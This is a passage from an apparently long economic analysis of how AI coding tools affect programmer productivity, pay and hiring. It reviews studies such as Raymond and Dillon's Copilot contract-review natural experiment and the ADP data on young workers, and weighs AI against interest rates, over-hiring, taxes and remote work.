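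Language probably explains little of the difference in use between countries. France has about the same share of AI users as English-speaking Ireland, and Python's keywords are in English everywhere. Microsoft does, however, attribute some of the recent growth in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better.

European regulation could matter more, by discouraging companies, which may be sending clients' data or their own secret code to an American supplier. Giray and colleagues note that developers in many countries worry about this. Regulation does not seem to put individuals off AI in general, since the EU's data protection rules apply in France, Ireland and Norway, and all three are far ahead of the United States on access. Worries about confidentiality should hardly affect open-source code, which is already public, so if regulation is a serious obstacle, the gap between American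 and European companies is wider than the five or six points on GitHub.

Firm size may also affect how quickly a country adopts AI coding tools. Negotiating the contract, checking the security and training the staff cost a firm with 20 programmers nearly as much as one with 200. Small firms therefore have less reason to adopt the tools, and a country with more small firms would adopt them more slowly. The GitHub data cannot be used to test this explanation because they do not identify employers.

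Industry mix affects use per head. Across US states, a 1% larger share of computer and mathematical workers goes with 0.36% more Claude use per head, and this share alone accounts for nearly two-thirds of the differences between states, according to Anthropic. Industry mix is a weaker explanation for the GitHub gap, because the GitHub figures cover only developers. It could still contribute if, for example, a larger share of American Python developers work on machine learning and so tried the new tools early.

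High pay may itself increase adoption. Suppose a tool costs $1,200 a year and saves 2% of a programmer's time. For an American programmer who costs the employer $150,000 a year, that time is worth $3,000. For an Indian programmer who costs $30,000, it is worth $600, which is less than the tool's price. For a German programmer who costs $80,000, it is worth $1,600, which still covers the price, so pay explains India's lag better than Germany's. Anthropic similarly found that countries with 1% higher GDP per head use Claude about 0.7% more. American GDP per head is about 50% higher than Germany's, which would predict about a third more use, but actual use is about twice as high.

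### How much more programmers produce with the tools

Higher adoption can affect pay only if the tools make programmers more productive. Daniotti and colleagues estimated this effect by comparing each American developer's work across quarters, after removing changes common to everyone. An increase in AI use from zero to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits. The gain came entirely from senior developers, whose commits rose by 6.2%. Early-career developers used AI more but showed no statistically significant gain, perhaps because they are slower to spot mistakes in AI-written code.

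The 3.6% estimate could be too low or too high. The researchers infer each person's AI use from a small number of functions, so they mistake some light users for heavy users and vice versa. This error makes the effect seem smaller than it is, and correcting for it raises the estimate substantially. But the estimate could also be too high, because a developer who starts a new project may write more code and use AI more without one causing the other. Comparing each developer with themselves over time does not remove this problem.

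Effects are larger in most randomised trials. In the best-known one, which Giray and colleagues describe, developers with GitHub Copilot finished a standard programming task 55.8% faster. In another, AI tools slowed experienced developers down by 19% because they spent so much time writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. Trials usually compare people who have access to a tool with people who don't, regardless of how much they use it. Daniotti and colleagues therefore converted an average of several trials and field experiments to their own scale, and got a productivity gain of 6.0% to 15.7% at 29% use.

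Most of these trials concern completion tools and chatbots. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers from 2022 to 2026 and matched each one who adopted a tool with a similar developer from a year earlier. Completion tools raised commits by about 40%. The total increase reached 140% with agents that work alongside the developer and 180% with agents that work unattended. Releases, the finished versions that users can install, rose by only 30%.

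Their explanation is that people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what comes out of one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. Suppose that finished output Y depends on code C and human review H, both starting at 1 and with equal weight:

Y = (½C⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

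The exponent of −3 corresponds to an elasticity of 0.25. If the amount of code doubles and review stays the same, output rises by 21%, and even with unlimited code it rises by only 26%. The equal weights are invented, but output would have a ceiling with any weights.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025, sharply in two marketplaces, but total use of new apps had not. This matters for pay because customers pay for software they use, not for commits.

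### Can adoption explain differences in pay?

At the end of 2024, use of AI coding tools was 5 to 6 percentage points higher in the United States than in Germany and France, and 9 points higher than in India. In a single software market, a region whose productivity grows 1% more than another's also sees its pay grow 1% more, so these gaps can be used to estimate a rough upper limit on how much the American lead could raise relative pay.

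If each extra percentage point of AI use raises output by the same percentage, the 3.6% gain at 29% use works out to about 0.12% per point. The lead over Germany and France would then raise output by 0.6% to 0.7%. The table repeats the calculation with the larger estimates.

| Productivity gain at 29% AI use | US lead over Germany and France | US lead over India |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6% (all developers on GitHub) | 0.6–0.7% | 1.1% |
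| 6.2% (senior developers on GitHub) | 1.0–1.3% | 1.9% |
| 6.0% (low estimate from trials) | 1.0–1.2% | 1.8% |
| 15.7% (high estimate from trials) | 2.5–3.1% | 4.6% |

Even on the highest estimate, the difference in AI use would make American programmers' pay only about 3% higher than that of German or French programmers. The actual gap is tens of percent and existed before the tools. To produce a 20% pay lead on the highest estimate, the United States would need to be 36 percentage points ahead in AI use. On the 3.6% estimate, no lead in AI use would be enough, because a country where AI wrote all the code would produce only 13% more than one where it wrote none.

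The assumption that pay rises by the full productivity gain is generous. If software markets were local, pay would rise by less or even fall. Daniotti and colleagues, who estimate that AI adds $23 billion to $38 billion worth of code a year in the United States, similarly point out that cheaper code benefits buyers partly at the expense of the programmers who sell it.

Other assumptions could make the ceiling too low. The 3.6% estimate comes from American developers only, and Europeans may gain less from the same amount of AI. At the extreme, if Americans gained 15.7% and Europeans nothing, the difference would be 15.7%. The calculation also excludes any effect on colleagues and assumes that open-source Python is typical of all software.

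The largest uncertainty is what has happened since 2024. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of American programmers and 40% of European ones now use every kind of tool that Demirer and colleagues studied, and gain as much from them as the adopters in that data did. Americans would be ahead by 21% in commits but only 5% in releases. Releases are much closer to what customers pay for, so 5% is the better guide to pay. If agents also start to take over reviewing and releasing, the two figures would move closer together, and a lead in adoption could matter much more than it did in 2024.

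## What firms do to hiring after adopting an AI coding tool

Companies that bought an AI coding tool already differed from those that did not before it went on sale, so comparing the two groups is a poor way to measure the tool's effect on hiring. Raymond and Dillon avoided this problem in their study of GitHub Copilot. Their study provides the best evidence so far on how a coding tool affects hiring, although its main estimate is imprecise.

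### Why adopters are a misleading guide

Raymond and Dillon followed 5,414 multinational companies from January 2021 to June 2025. These companies employ about 38% of the US programming workforce. By the end, 62% of them had bought Copilot. In September 2022, before the business version went on sale, the future buyers averaged 10,754 employees and the other firms averaged 4,218. The buyers' software engineering staff had grown 15.6% over the previous year, compared with 9.6% at the other firms.

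Simple comparisons of these firms can suggest opposite conclusions about whether AI creates programming jobs, because headcount rises while hiring falls. After buying Copilot, firms had 1.8% more technical staff than the comparison would predict, but hired 5.1% fewer technical workers. When Raymond and Dillon compared eventual buyers with other firms before and after the release of ChatGPT, the buyers' technical staff rose by 6.7% and their hiring fell by 10.1%.

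Both results could appear even if Copilot had no effect. Suppose a firm with 1,000 engineers hires heavily in the boom of 2021, reaches 1,150 by the end of 2022, and then only replaces people who leave. Compared with its average for 2021 and 2022, it now has more engineers and hires fewer, whether or not it has bought a coding tool. A firm that kept 1,000 engineers throughout shows neither change. The firms that later bought Copilot resembled the one that expanded, with hiring that rose more steeply in 2021 and fell more steeply in 2022.

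Firms that chose the tool would have differed from other firms even without it, which economists call selection bias. This bias probably explains much of the disagreement among studies of adopters, since some measure headcount and others measure hiring. Technical hiring began to fall in March 2022, ten months before companies could buy Copilot, so studies that compare occupations instead of firms may attribute an existing slump to AI.

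### A natural experiment from contract dates

All 5,414 firms were already customers of GitHub Enterprise, a non-AI service that large companies use to store code and review changes to it. Employees of such companies usually cannot install new software until legal, security and purchasing staff approve it, and bringing those staff together for a single product takes time. But they meet anyway to review the GitHub contract, about once a year, and GitHub and its customers had set the review dates before Copilot was available to companies.

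A firm with a review in February 2023 therefore had an easy opportunity to buy Copilot nine months before a firm with a review in November, for reasons unrelated to its hiring plans. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that had reached their review with firms still waiting for theirs in the same month. Firms with early and late reviews had similar hiring rates, industries and shares of software engineers, but the early ones were larger because GitHub's sales teams prioritized the biggest customers at the start of each year. Allowing firms of different sizes and industries to follow different trends hardly changed the results.

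Twelve months after a review, firms were about 20 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting. They were also hiring 7.6% fewer technical workers a month. This difference was statistically significant and began to appear about five months after the review. "Technical" covers eight roles, including software, data and cybersecurity engineers.

The 7.6% is an average across all the firms that had a review, and for most of them the review made no difference to whether they had Copilot. Some had already bought it, and others still did not want it. If reviews affect hiring only by leading firms to buy Copilot, the whole fall must come from the fifth or so of firms that bought it because of the review. The effect on those firms is then

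effect of adopting = (change in log hiring)/(change in the share of firms that have adopted)

With monthly data this is −0.079/0.193 = −0.41, a fall of about 34%. With quarterly data, which Raymond and Dillon use for their more detailed results, it is −0.073/0.215 = −0.34, a fall of 29%.

The 95% confidence interval for the 29% fall runs from a 61% fall to a 9% rise, so it includes zero. Dividing by a fifth makes the estimate about five times as large and increases its margin of error at least as much. In slides from July 2026, Raymond and Dillon reported a 36% fall, with an interval that excluded zero. The matching monthly estimate in the November paper is a 34% fall, so the size of the effect has barely changed, but the 29% figure that the paper emphasises is less certain than the 36% in the slides.

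The table gives the quarterly estimates a year after the review, converted from logarithms to percentages.

| Outcome | Change at all reviewed firms | Implied change at firms that adopted because of the review | 95% interval for the implied change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical hires | −7% | −29% | −61% to +9% |
| Junior software engineers hired | −10% | −40% | −72% to +1% |
| Experienced software engineers hired | −3% | −15% | −56% to +64% |
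| Systems and infrastructure engineers hired | +5% | +24% | −22% to +122% |
| Technical separations | +3% | +17% | −28% to +89% |

Raymond and Dillon found no detectable rise in separations, so these firms seem to have hired less rather than dismissed people. Across all reviewed firms, the monthly data rule out a rise in separations of more than about 12%, but for the firms that adopted because of a review, the interval is too wide to rule out a large rise.

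The number of technical staff did not change detectably either, which is unsurprising after only a year. The average firm in the sample has 823 technical workers and hires 17.7 a month, so a 7.6% cut in hiring means about 16 fewer hires in a year, or 2% of the technical staff. Raymond and Dillon estimate that headcount fell by 1.6%, which is close to that 2% but too small for their data to distinguish from no change.

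Firms also had about 14% fewer technical job postings open a year after the review, though this estimate is only weakly significant. The postings did not stay open detectably longer, so firms probably wanted fewer people, not just people with AI skills who were hard to find.

### Which jobs firms stopped filling

To see where hiring fell, Raymond and Dillon measured how much coding each technical role involves. They had a language model read descriptions of jobs that workers had started between 2018 and 2022, without the job titles, and estimate the share of duties that consisted of writing, testing, explaining or fixing code. Software engineers scored highest at 47%, followed by application developers, data engineers and quality-assurance engineers. Infrastructure, cybersecurity, systems and design engineers scored between 5% and 19%.

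Hiring fell in junior jobs with a lot of coding. Neither seniority nor the amount of coding predicted by itself where hiring fell. The estimates for junior hiring are negative in the four roles with the most coding and positive in the other four. Experienced hiring shows no such pattern.

The gap between junior and experienced hiring widened by 0.227 log units more in the roles with the most coding than in the other technical roles, nearly four times the standard error. This contrast is more convincing than the overall 29% because a general hiring freeze, or one that hit all juniors equally, would not produce it. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption reduces that share to 52%.

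They use a simple identity to interpret the contrast. For any group of workers in a firm, such as junior software engineers,

Δln L = Δln T + Δln m − Δln a

where *L* is the labour the firm needs from the group, *T* is the firm's total amount of software work, *m* is the group's share of that work, and *a* is the group's productivity. If cheaper software leads a firm to take on more projects, *T* rises equally for everyone. A difference between juniors and experienced engineers must therefore come from *m* or *a*: either the firm has given some of the juniors' work to others, or the tool has saved more labour on the tasks juniors do. The data cannot show which. In many experiments, novices gain the most from AI, so the tool may have reduced demand for junior engineers partly by making each of them more productive.

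Raymond and Dillon suggest that junior engineers' coding is also easier to separate from the rest of the job. A manager can specify a small feature, assign it and check the result. A senior engineer with Copilot might now write that feature in less time than it takes to explain it to a new recruit. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from design decisions and coordination with other teams.

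Firms did not hire detectably fewer experienced software engineers, but they seem to have become choosier. Three to four quarters after a review, newly hired experienced engineers had on average 1.3 more years since their bachelor's degree, and the share with a master's or doctorate was 4.7 percentage points higher. Hires from outside the firm fell by about 13%, while the number of jobs filled from inside did not change detectably. Junior hires' qualifications also showed no detectable change.

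But the experience figure is probably too high. Like the 7.6%, it is an average over all reviewed firms. If only the fifth or so that adopted because of the review changed their behaviour, their experienced hires would have to average more than six extra years of experience, when the usual average is under nine. The lower end of the margin of error implies a year and a half, which is more believable. Degree dates are also missing for about half of the jobs. Firms may well have raised their standards, but by less than the central estimate suggests.

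### Could the reviews themselves explain the fall?

The calculation fails if contract reviews reduce hiring for some reason other than Copilot. For example, a company might set its annual technology budget at about the same time and cut hiring then. Raymond and Dillon ran several placebo tests, which look for an effect where Copilot could not have caused one.

One placebo test moved each firm's review date back by a year, to before Copilot's launch. Hiring did not fall detectably after these placebo dates, but this is limited evidence because the test can follow firms for only two quarters before Copilot arrives, and the real effect appears mostly in the third and fourth. Technical hiring was down by about 5% two quarters after the real reviews and by about 3% two quarters after the placebo dates, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The result for junior software engineers is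 more reassuring because their placebo estimate is almost exactly zero.

The test on accountants is better. Nearly all of the firms employ accountants, and a general hiring freeze or an office-wide purchase of AI tools should affect them too. A year after the review, accountant hiring had not fallen. A freeze limited to the technology department would not affect accountants, but it should have reduced hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers, and Raymond and Dillon found no sign of that.

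Firms do not appear to have bought Copilot in anticipation of a contract review. Among firms that did not yet have it, about 4% bought it each month until the review month, when the rate jumped. The tests suggest that contract reviews are a sound basis for comparison. The main weakness seems to be that the reviews changed the decisions of only a small number of firms.

Dillon works at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft owns GitHub. It is unclear which way this conflict of interest would bias the results, since Microsoft might like evidence that Copilot saves labour but not headlines about lost junior jobs. A bigger problem is that outsiders would find the analysis hard to repeat, because it depends on GitHub's own sales records.

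The study does not measure wages, so it cannot show whether the engineers firms still hired earned more or less. It covers large, established companies, 47 years old on average, whereas a start-up might respond to cheaper software by expanding. It also covers only the first wave of AI coding tools, which mainly completed programmers' code. Coding agents could replace more junior work or start to affect experienced engineers. The study found no detectable shift in hiring to India, but its estimates for India are very imprecise.

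### How much of the hiring slump was due to Copilot?

Technical hiring at the average firm in the study fell 29%, from 55.3 people a quarter in 2022 to 39.2 in 2024. The estimated effect of adopting Copilot is also 29%, but the match is a coincidence. Raymond and Dillon give three estimates of Copilot's share of the drop of 16 hires a quarter, based on different assumptions about which firms the tool affected.

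The lowest estimate, 10%, applies the average effect of a review to every firm. Adjusting only for adopters being larger and hiring more people raises it to 19%. Both figures count only the effect on firms that bought Copilot because of a review, so they understate its total effect unless the firms that would have bought it anyway did not cut hiring.

In the highest estimate, Copilot accounts for 51% of the overall fall in hiring. This estimate is based on the assumption that every firm with Copilot cut its hiring by 29%, as much as the firms that bought it because of a contract review. About half of the firms had Copilot by 2024, so these cuts would account for about half of the 29% overall fall. But firms that bought Copilot without waiting for a review may have had ambitious software projects and so cut hiring less. They could also have cut more, so 51% is not an upper limit.

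All three shares also depend on an estimate whose true value could be zero. They are based on jobs lost at the firms in the study, but some of the people those firms did not hire will have found programming work elsewhere. Even if the 51% share is right, about half of the slump had other causes, such as higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom.

### Evidence from other firms and from job advertisements

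In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) studied adoption across all occupations at a much larger group of firms, about 281,000 in the United States. They did not know which tools the firms had bought, so they searched nearly 200 million job postings for "GenAI integrators", people hired to build generative AI into a company's work. They counted any firm that had advertised for one as an adopter, and found 10,433 adopters by March 2025.

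Junior employment at adopters fell by about 9% relative to other firms in the six quarters after ChatGPT's release, while senior employment kept growing. Among juniors at adopters, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 7% relative to the least exposed. The cause was again lower hiring, and separations of junior staff declined.

Hosseini and Lichtinger put the fall in junior hiring at about 80%, which is misleading. Adopters hired four fewer juniors a quarter than expected, but Hosseini and Lichtinger divide this by the average for all firms, which is five juniors a quarter. Adopters are about five times as large as other firms and hired about 30 people a quarter on average, roughly half of them junior, so their junior hiring fell by closer to 27%. That is still large, and not far from Raymond and Dillon's estimates.

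Selection bias is a bigger danger here because firms chose whether and when to adopt. Hosseini and Lichtinger offer some good evidence against it. Junior employment at adopters and other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022, and comparing juniors with seniors in the same firm removes anything that affected the whole firm. They also found that adopters had not reacted more strongly than other firms to unexpected interest-rate changes between 2015 and 2021. But rates rose faster in 2022 and 2023 than at any time in those years, so this test may not rule out a stronger reaction by adopters to the later increases.

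Junior employment at adopters began to fall in the first quarter of 2023, when only about one in twenty of these firms had advertised for an integrator, so adoption itself does not easily explain the timing. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over soon, which would be cheaper than hiring people and dismissing them later. They cannot test this directly. When they instead measured time from each firm's first integrator posting, junior employment began to fall about two quarters after the posting and was down 8% after eight quarters. This fits better with an effect of adoption itself than with firms acting in anticipation.

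Westby, Modestino and Cheng (2026), in *Generative AI and the Redefinition of Entry-Level Software Work*, used a database of nearly all US online job postings to compare software developer vacancies asking for up to three years' experience with those asking for four or more. They did not measure adoption, so their comparison does not depend on which firms chose to adopt. In the year after ChatGPT's release, junior vacancies fell by 14–15% relative to senior ones. This fall was larger than in other computer occupations and occurred mainly at larger firms and in larger cities. There was no such fall in mechanical engineering, where AI can do less of the work.

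Part of this fall may reflect employers rewriting advertisements rather than offering fewer jobs. Suppose employers post 100 junior and 100 senior vacancies, then raise the requirement in eight of the junior ones from three years of experience to four. If those eight now count as senior, there are 92 junior and 108 senior vacancies. The ratio of junior to senior vacancies has fallen by 15%, although employers want as many developers as before. Westby and colleagues found that such changes were common, and that average experience requirements rose mostly because employers asked for more experience under the same job titles. The remaining junior vacancies put more emphasis on problem solving, communication and attention to detail, but not on specialist AI skills.

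Other research has also found employers rewriting jobs. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) measured the share of advertised tasks that AI could speed up, using US job postings from all sectors. That share rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, about half of the decline came from employers advertising fewer AI-exposed jobs, and about two-fifths came from changes in the tasks listed for similar jobs.

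Junior software vacancies fell almost immediately after ChatGPT's release, as did junior employment in Hosseini and Lichtinger's study. Companies could not buy Copilot until January 2023, and Raymond and Dillon saw no clear change in hiring for about five months after a contract review. The tools can hardly have replaced much junior work by then. The early drop more likely reflects what employers expected AI to do, or the slump in technology hiring. Westby and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons may not fully remove the slump's effect.

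The evidence also conflicts on whether entry-level jobs now require more experience. Employers ask for more experience in the advertisements, but Raymond and Dillon found no change in the experience of the junior software engineers whom firms hired. Employers may accept less than they advertise for. Or, if an employer asks for five years' experience instead of three, the person hired may no longer count as junior in the hiring data.

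## Programming jobs in the United States since 2022

National data show that the number of programming jobs has kept growing since 2022, but much more slowly than before, and that the youngest workers have fared worse. Studies of individual firms cannot measure the national total, because some people whom one firm does not hire find work at another. It is hard to say how much of these changes is due to AI, because in 2022 interest rates also rose, a hiring boom ended and the tax treatment of software spending became less favourable.

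### The slowdown in coder employment

Crane and Soto compared employment growth in a group of programming-intensive occupations ("coders") before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Before the release, coder employment grew by about 4.9% a year, while all private employment grew by 1.3%. Since then, coder employment has grown by about 1% a year.

A slump in the industries that employ coders could produce this slowdown without any help from AI. To allow for that, Crane and Soto calculated how fast coder employment would have grown if coders had kept a constant share of each industry's workforce:

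expected growth = Σ sᵢ · gᵢ

Here *sᵢ* is the share of all coders who work in industry *i*, and *gᵢ* is the growth in that industry's employment, excluding coders. Suppose that 60% of coders work for software contractors and 40% for banks. If contractors employ 5% more people in other jobs than a year ago, and banks employ the same number, coder employment should have grown by 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 0% = 3%. If it grew by only 1%, the two-point shortfall is due to something specific to coders.

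| Annual growth in coder employment | All industries | Industries with over 10% coders | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 4.9% | 6.1% | 3.9% |
| After ChatGPT | 1.0% | −0.1% | 1.9% |
| Change, in percentage points | −3.9 | −6.2 | −2.0 |
| Change relative to expected growth | −3.2 | −3.6 | −3.0 |

By these estimates, how the industries that employ coders performed explains only 0.7 points of the 3.9-point slowdown, and the other 3.2 points are specific to the occupation. As a check, Crane and Soto repeated the analysis for the fifth of workers whose jobs involve the least AI use and found no detectable change in growth in those jobs. When they excluded 2022 and 2023 from the data, growth in those jobs fell by about one point, compared with 4.4 points for coders.

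Crane and Soto also tried the method on older cases where the cause is fairly well known. The number of bank tellers stayed roughly flat after 1980, even though growth in banking should have raised it dramatically, which fits the spread of cash machines. The number of sewing machine operators fell mostly because the American textile industry was shrinking. Data entry keyers suffered a shock specific to their occupation from the 1990s, for which Crane and Soto suggest the internet and offshoring as possible reasons. Similarly, if American firms moved programming work to India but kept their sales and support staff at home, the method would show the same kind of shock to coders as it would from AI.

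The method also assumes that when an industry grows or shrinks, all its occupations grow or shrink in proportion. But a software company in a slump may cancel new products, which need coders, and keep the people who serve existing customers. The fall in coders' share of jobs would then look like a shock specific to their occupation, even though the slump caused it.

I would put more weight on a discrepancy between two surveys, since it could change the size of the estimate.

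The estimates above come from the household survey, in which annual growth in the benchmark for industries with many coders slowed by 2.7 points (the 6.2-point slowdown less the 3.6 points specific to coders, before rounding). In the employers' payroll survey, which has a far larger sample, total employment in such industries grew by 3.8% a year before the pandemic and 4.7% a year during it, then shrank by 1% a year, a slowdown of about five points. The comparison is rough, because the payroll figures include the coders themselves and the two lists of industries differ somewhat. But if the benchmark were built from the payroll survey, the industry slump would probably account for more of the slowdown, leaving less for AI to explain.

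The timing is also ambiguous. Coder employment fell clearly behind the benchmark only in mid-2024, a delay that AI could plausibly explain if firms waited to see what the tools could do. But a statistical test for breaks in the trend found one in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT. Crane and Soto suspect that the test merged the end of the pandemic with a later effect of AI, but say their sample is too noisy to settle the matter.

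Crane and Soto's best-known figure is a shortfall of roughly 500,000 coder jobs that firms never created. There were about 5.7 million coder jobs in November 2022, and three years of growth at 3% a year below normal leaves a shortfall of 5.7 million × (1 − 0.97³). Crane and Soto do not conclude that AI eliminated 500,000 jobs from the economy. Most of the people affected would have found other work, and some may now write software under another job title, such as manager. AI may also have raised employment in other occupations, which their method cannot detect. Firms may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to save labour later, not because it was already doing so.

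The AI industry's demand for programmers offsets little of the shortfall. Crane and Soto put the combined staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at under 15,000. Multiplying that number by six to allow for start-ups and the AI groups at other companies would still give less than 2% of American coders.

### The shortfall among workers aged 22 to 25

The household survey is too small to follow young programmers reliably. Brynjolfsson and colleagues instead used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, for firms that appear in every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths.

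Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89/110 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and neither this study nor Crane and Soto's found a similar break in pay.

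The 19% covers all exposed occupations, including accountants and customer service staff. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the ADP figures every month. For software developers alone, it reports large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines in the next-youngest groups and growth among older developers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) put the fall among young developers at 20%. A fall of that size has little effect on total employment because workers aged 22 to 25 held only 7.4% of the jobs in the sample in 2022.

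Firms reduced the number of young workers mostly by hiring fewer of them. Since 2022, hiring and separations have slowed for workers of all ages. Separations slowed at least as much for young workers in highly exposed occupations as for those in the least exposed ones, so dismissals cannot explain the gap. Raymond and Dillon found the same pattern at firms that bought Copilot.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young workers lost jobs in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to Claude, but not in those where people tend to use it to learn or to improve their own work. This makes AI a more likely cause of the losses than factors unrelated to how people use it.

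There are three main reasons for caution. The first is that the relative decline in young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations began before ChatGPT came out. Early in the pandemic, their employment rose relative to the least exposed occupations, by about 13 percentage points by mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and this reversal was roughly complete by November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. The other 17 points took young exposed workers below their position in 2018 and 2019, so a return to normal doesn't explain the whole fall. But the causes of the earlier decline may have persisted after 2022.

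The estimate also shrinks when the researchers compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates. The table gives the percentage-point change in employment for workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed.

| Held constant | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
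| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Controlling for education halves the estimate for firms in the data since 2018 and leaves it only weakly significant. It cuts the other estimate by more than two-thirds, to a level indistinguishable from zero. Whether these smaller figures are better depends on why education matters. They are better if the pandemic damaged students' education and employers now think less of recent graduates. But if AI replaces the kind of knowledge colleges teach, holding education constant removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. There is also little to compare, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% college graduates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two estimates as the ends of a range.

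Finally, the gap is much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth fell behind those in the least exposed fifth by 13 points in the ADP data but by only 2 points in the survey, which is not distinguishable from zero. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights responses may explain part of the difference between the two sources. Most of the difference comes from education, health care and public administration. The sources nearly agree, showing gaps of 23 and 21 points, in professional, information and financial services, which include software contractors and software companies. The ADP figures may therefore not reflect the whole economy, but they are more reliable for programmers.

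### Interest rates, over-hiring, taxes and remote work

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Higher rates discourage projects that cost money now and pay off years later, as many software projects do. If higher rates were the main cause of the job losses, employment should have fallen most in occupations that lost jobs after earlier rate rises, and the losses should have eased once rates stopped rising.

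The results fit neither prediction. Controlling for interest-rate sensitivity barely changes the gap for young workers, and occupations with high AI exposure tend to have low sensitivity. This test is weaker than it looks because the sensitivity scores predate 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make or build things, so they may miss the effect of tighter funding on software start-ups. The timing is stronger evidence, since the gap kept widening until mid-2026, even after rates had stabilised and then fallen.

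Comparing workers within the same firm removes the effect of any shock to the whole firm, including a loss of funding. Earlier editions of the ADP study used these comparisons for their main results. In the newest edition, the within-firm estimates still point towards fewer young workers in jobs exposed to AI, but *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that these estimates have become more sensitive to the choice of method. Interest rates therefore remain a possible cause of part of the decline, especially before 2024.

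Pandemic over-hiring is a better explanation for the slump in total demand. According to Indeed's *2025 Tech Talent Report* (2025), American tech job postings more than doubled between February 2020 and early 2022. Employment at software publishers grew by more than 10% a year until ChatGPT's release and has hardly grown since. Crane and Soto found that employment in industries with many coders has grown since 2020 by as much as its pre-pandemic growth would predict, so these industries expanded too fast and then returned to trend.

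An overstaffed firm can hire very little for a long time. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 programmers, has 1,150 and loses 3% of them each quarter. If it replaces half of those who leave, it needs about nine quarters to eliminate the excess. A firm that started in late 2022 would finish in early 2025, when software job postings began to recover. CIO Dive reported that Laura Ullrich, an economist at Indeed, also attributed part of the hiring slowdown to overstaffing.

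Over-hiring could explain some of the damage to young workers. People usually start jobs exposed to AI after college, so a general hiring freeze keeps out new graduates while older workers keep their jobs. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations that rarely require a degree, where many people start work before 22. Companies should also have shed their excess staff by 2025, yet the shortfall grew from 15% to 19% in the following year.

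The tax change took effect in 2022 under a 2017 law. Until then, a company could deduct all its software development costs, including programmers' salaries, in the year it spent the money. After the change, it had to spread the deduction for domestic work over five years. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in programmers' salaries made no profit, but it could deduct at most a fifth of those salaries in the first year, so it owed tax on at least $800,000.

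This change made programmers in particular more expensive, unlike a rise in interest rates, so Crane and Soto's industry benchmark does not remove its effect. It should have done the most harm in software-heavy industries, which do much of the country's software research and development, but the occupation-specific slowdown was nearly as large in other industries, at 3.0 points a year compared with 3.6 in software-heavy ones. Crane and Soto note that studies disagree about the law's effect on research spending. One found a fall, while another, which covered more firms and a longer period, found no reduction in companies' own research.

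Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue against the tax explanation because the gap for young workers hardly changes when they exclude computer occupations, and shrinks only slightly when they exclude technology firms. This shows that the tax change did not cause the decline among young accountants or customer service staff. But because the test leaves out programmers, the tax change could still have caused the loss of some programming jobs, particularly at small companies short of cash.

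Remote work might make beginners less attractive to hire, because they learn less when their colleagues are not in the room. If so, it should reduce junior hiring wherever people can work from home, whether or not AI can do the job. The economists Lambert and Schindler used online career profiles and job postings, and found that accounting for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and the fall in junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with payroll data, and found that AI exposure still predicted a decline. They also found a gap among occupations that people cannot do from home.

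One group defines juniors by role and the other by age, and neither result settles the question for programmers. Nearly all programming jobs are both highly exposed to AI and easy to do from home, so comparing programmers with each other cannot separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The two causes may also combine, because a manager who already assigns work to a remote junior through written tickets can assign the same tickets to a coding agent.

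The dates help separate these causes of the decline. Tech postings began to fall in early 2022, and less experienced applicants were hit hardest, according to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience requirements have tightened amid the tech hiring freeze* (2025). AI coding tools cannot have caused that. With the fullest set of controls, the decline among young workers in jobs exposed to AI becomes statistically significant only in 2024, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab attributes the earlier losses mostly to other factors. Coder employment also fell behind its benchmark in 2024. AI therefore explains the continued weakness in junior hiring since then much better than the first two years of the slump, which it explains poorly.

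### Job postings up to late 2026

Software job postings fell by more than half in 2022 and 2023, stayed mostly flat in 2024 and then began to recover. Indeed Hiring Lab, the job site's research arm, found that they rose by almost 15% between late February 2025, when Anthropic introduced Claude Code, and mid-2026. Postings for all jobs fell by 7% over the same period. Software postings were still 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level, while postings overall were back at theirs.

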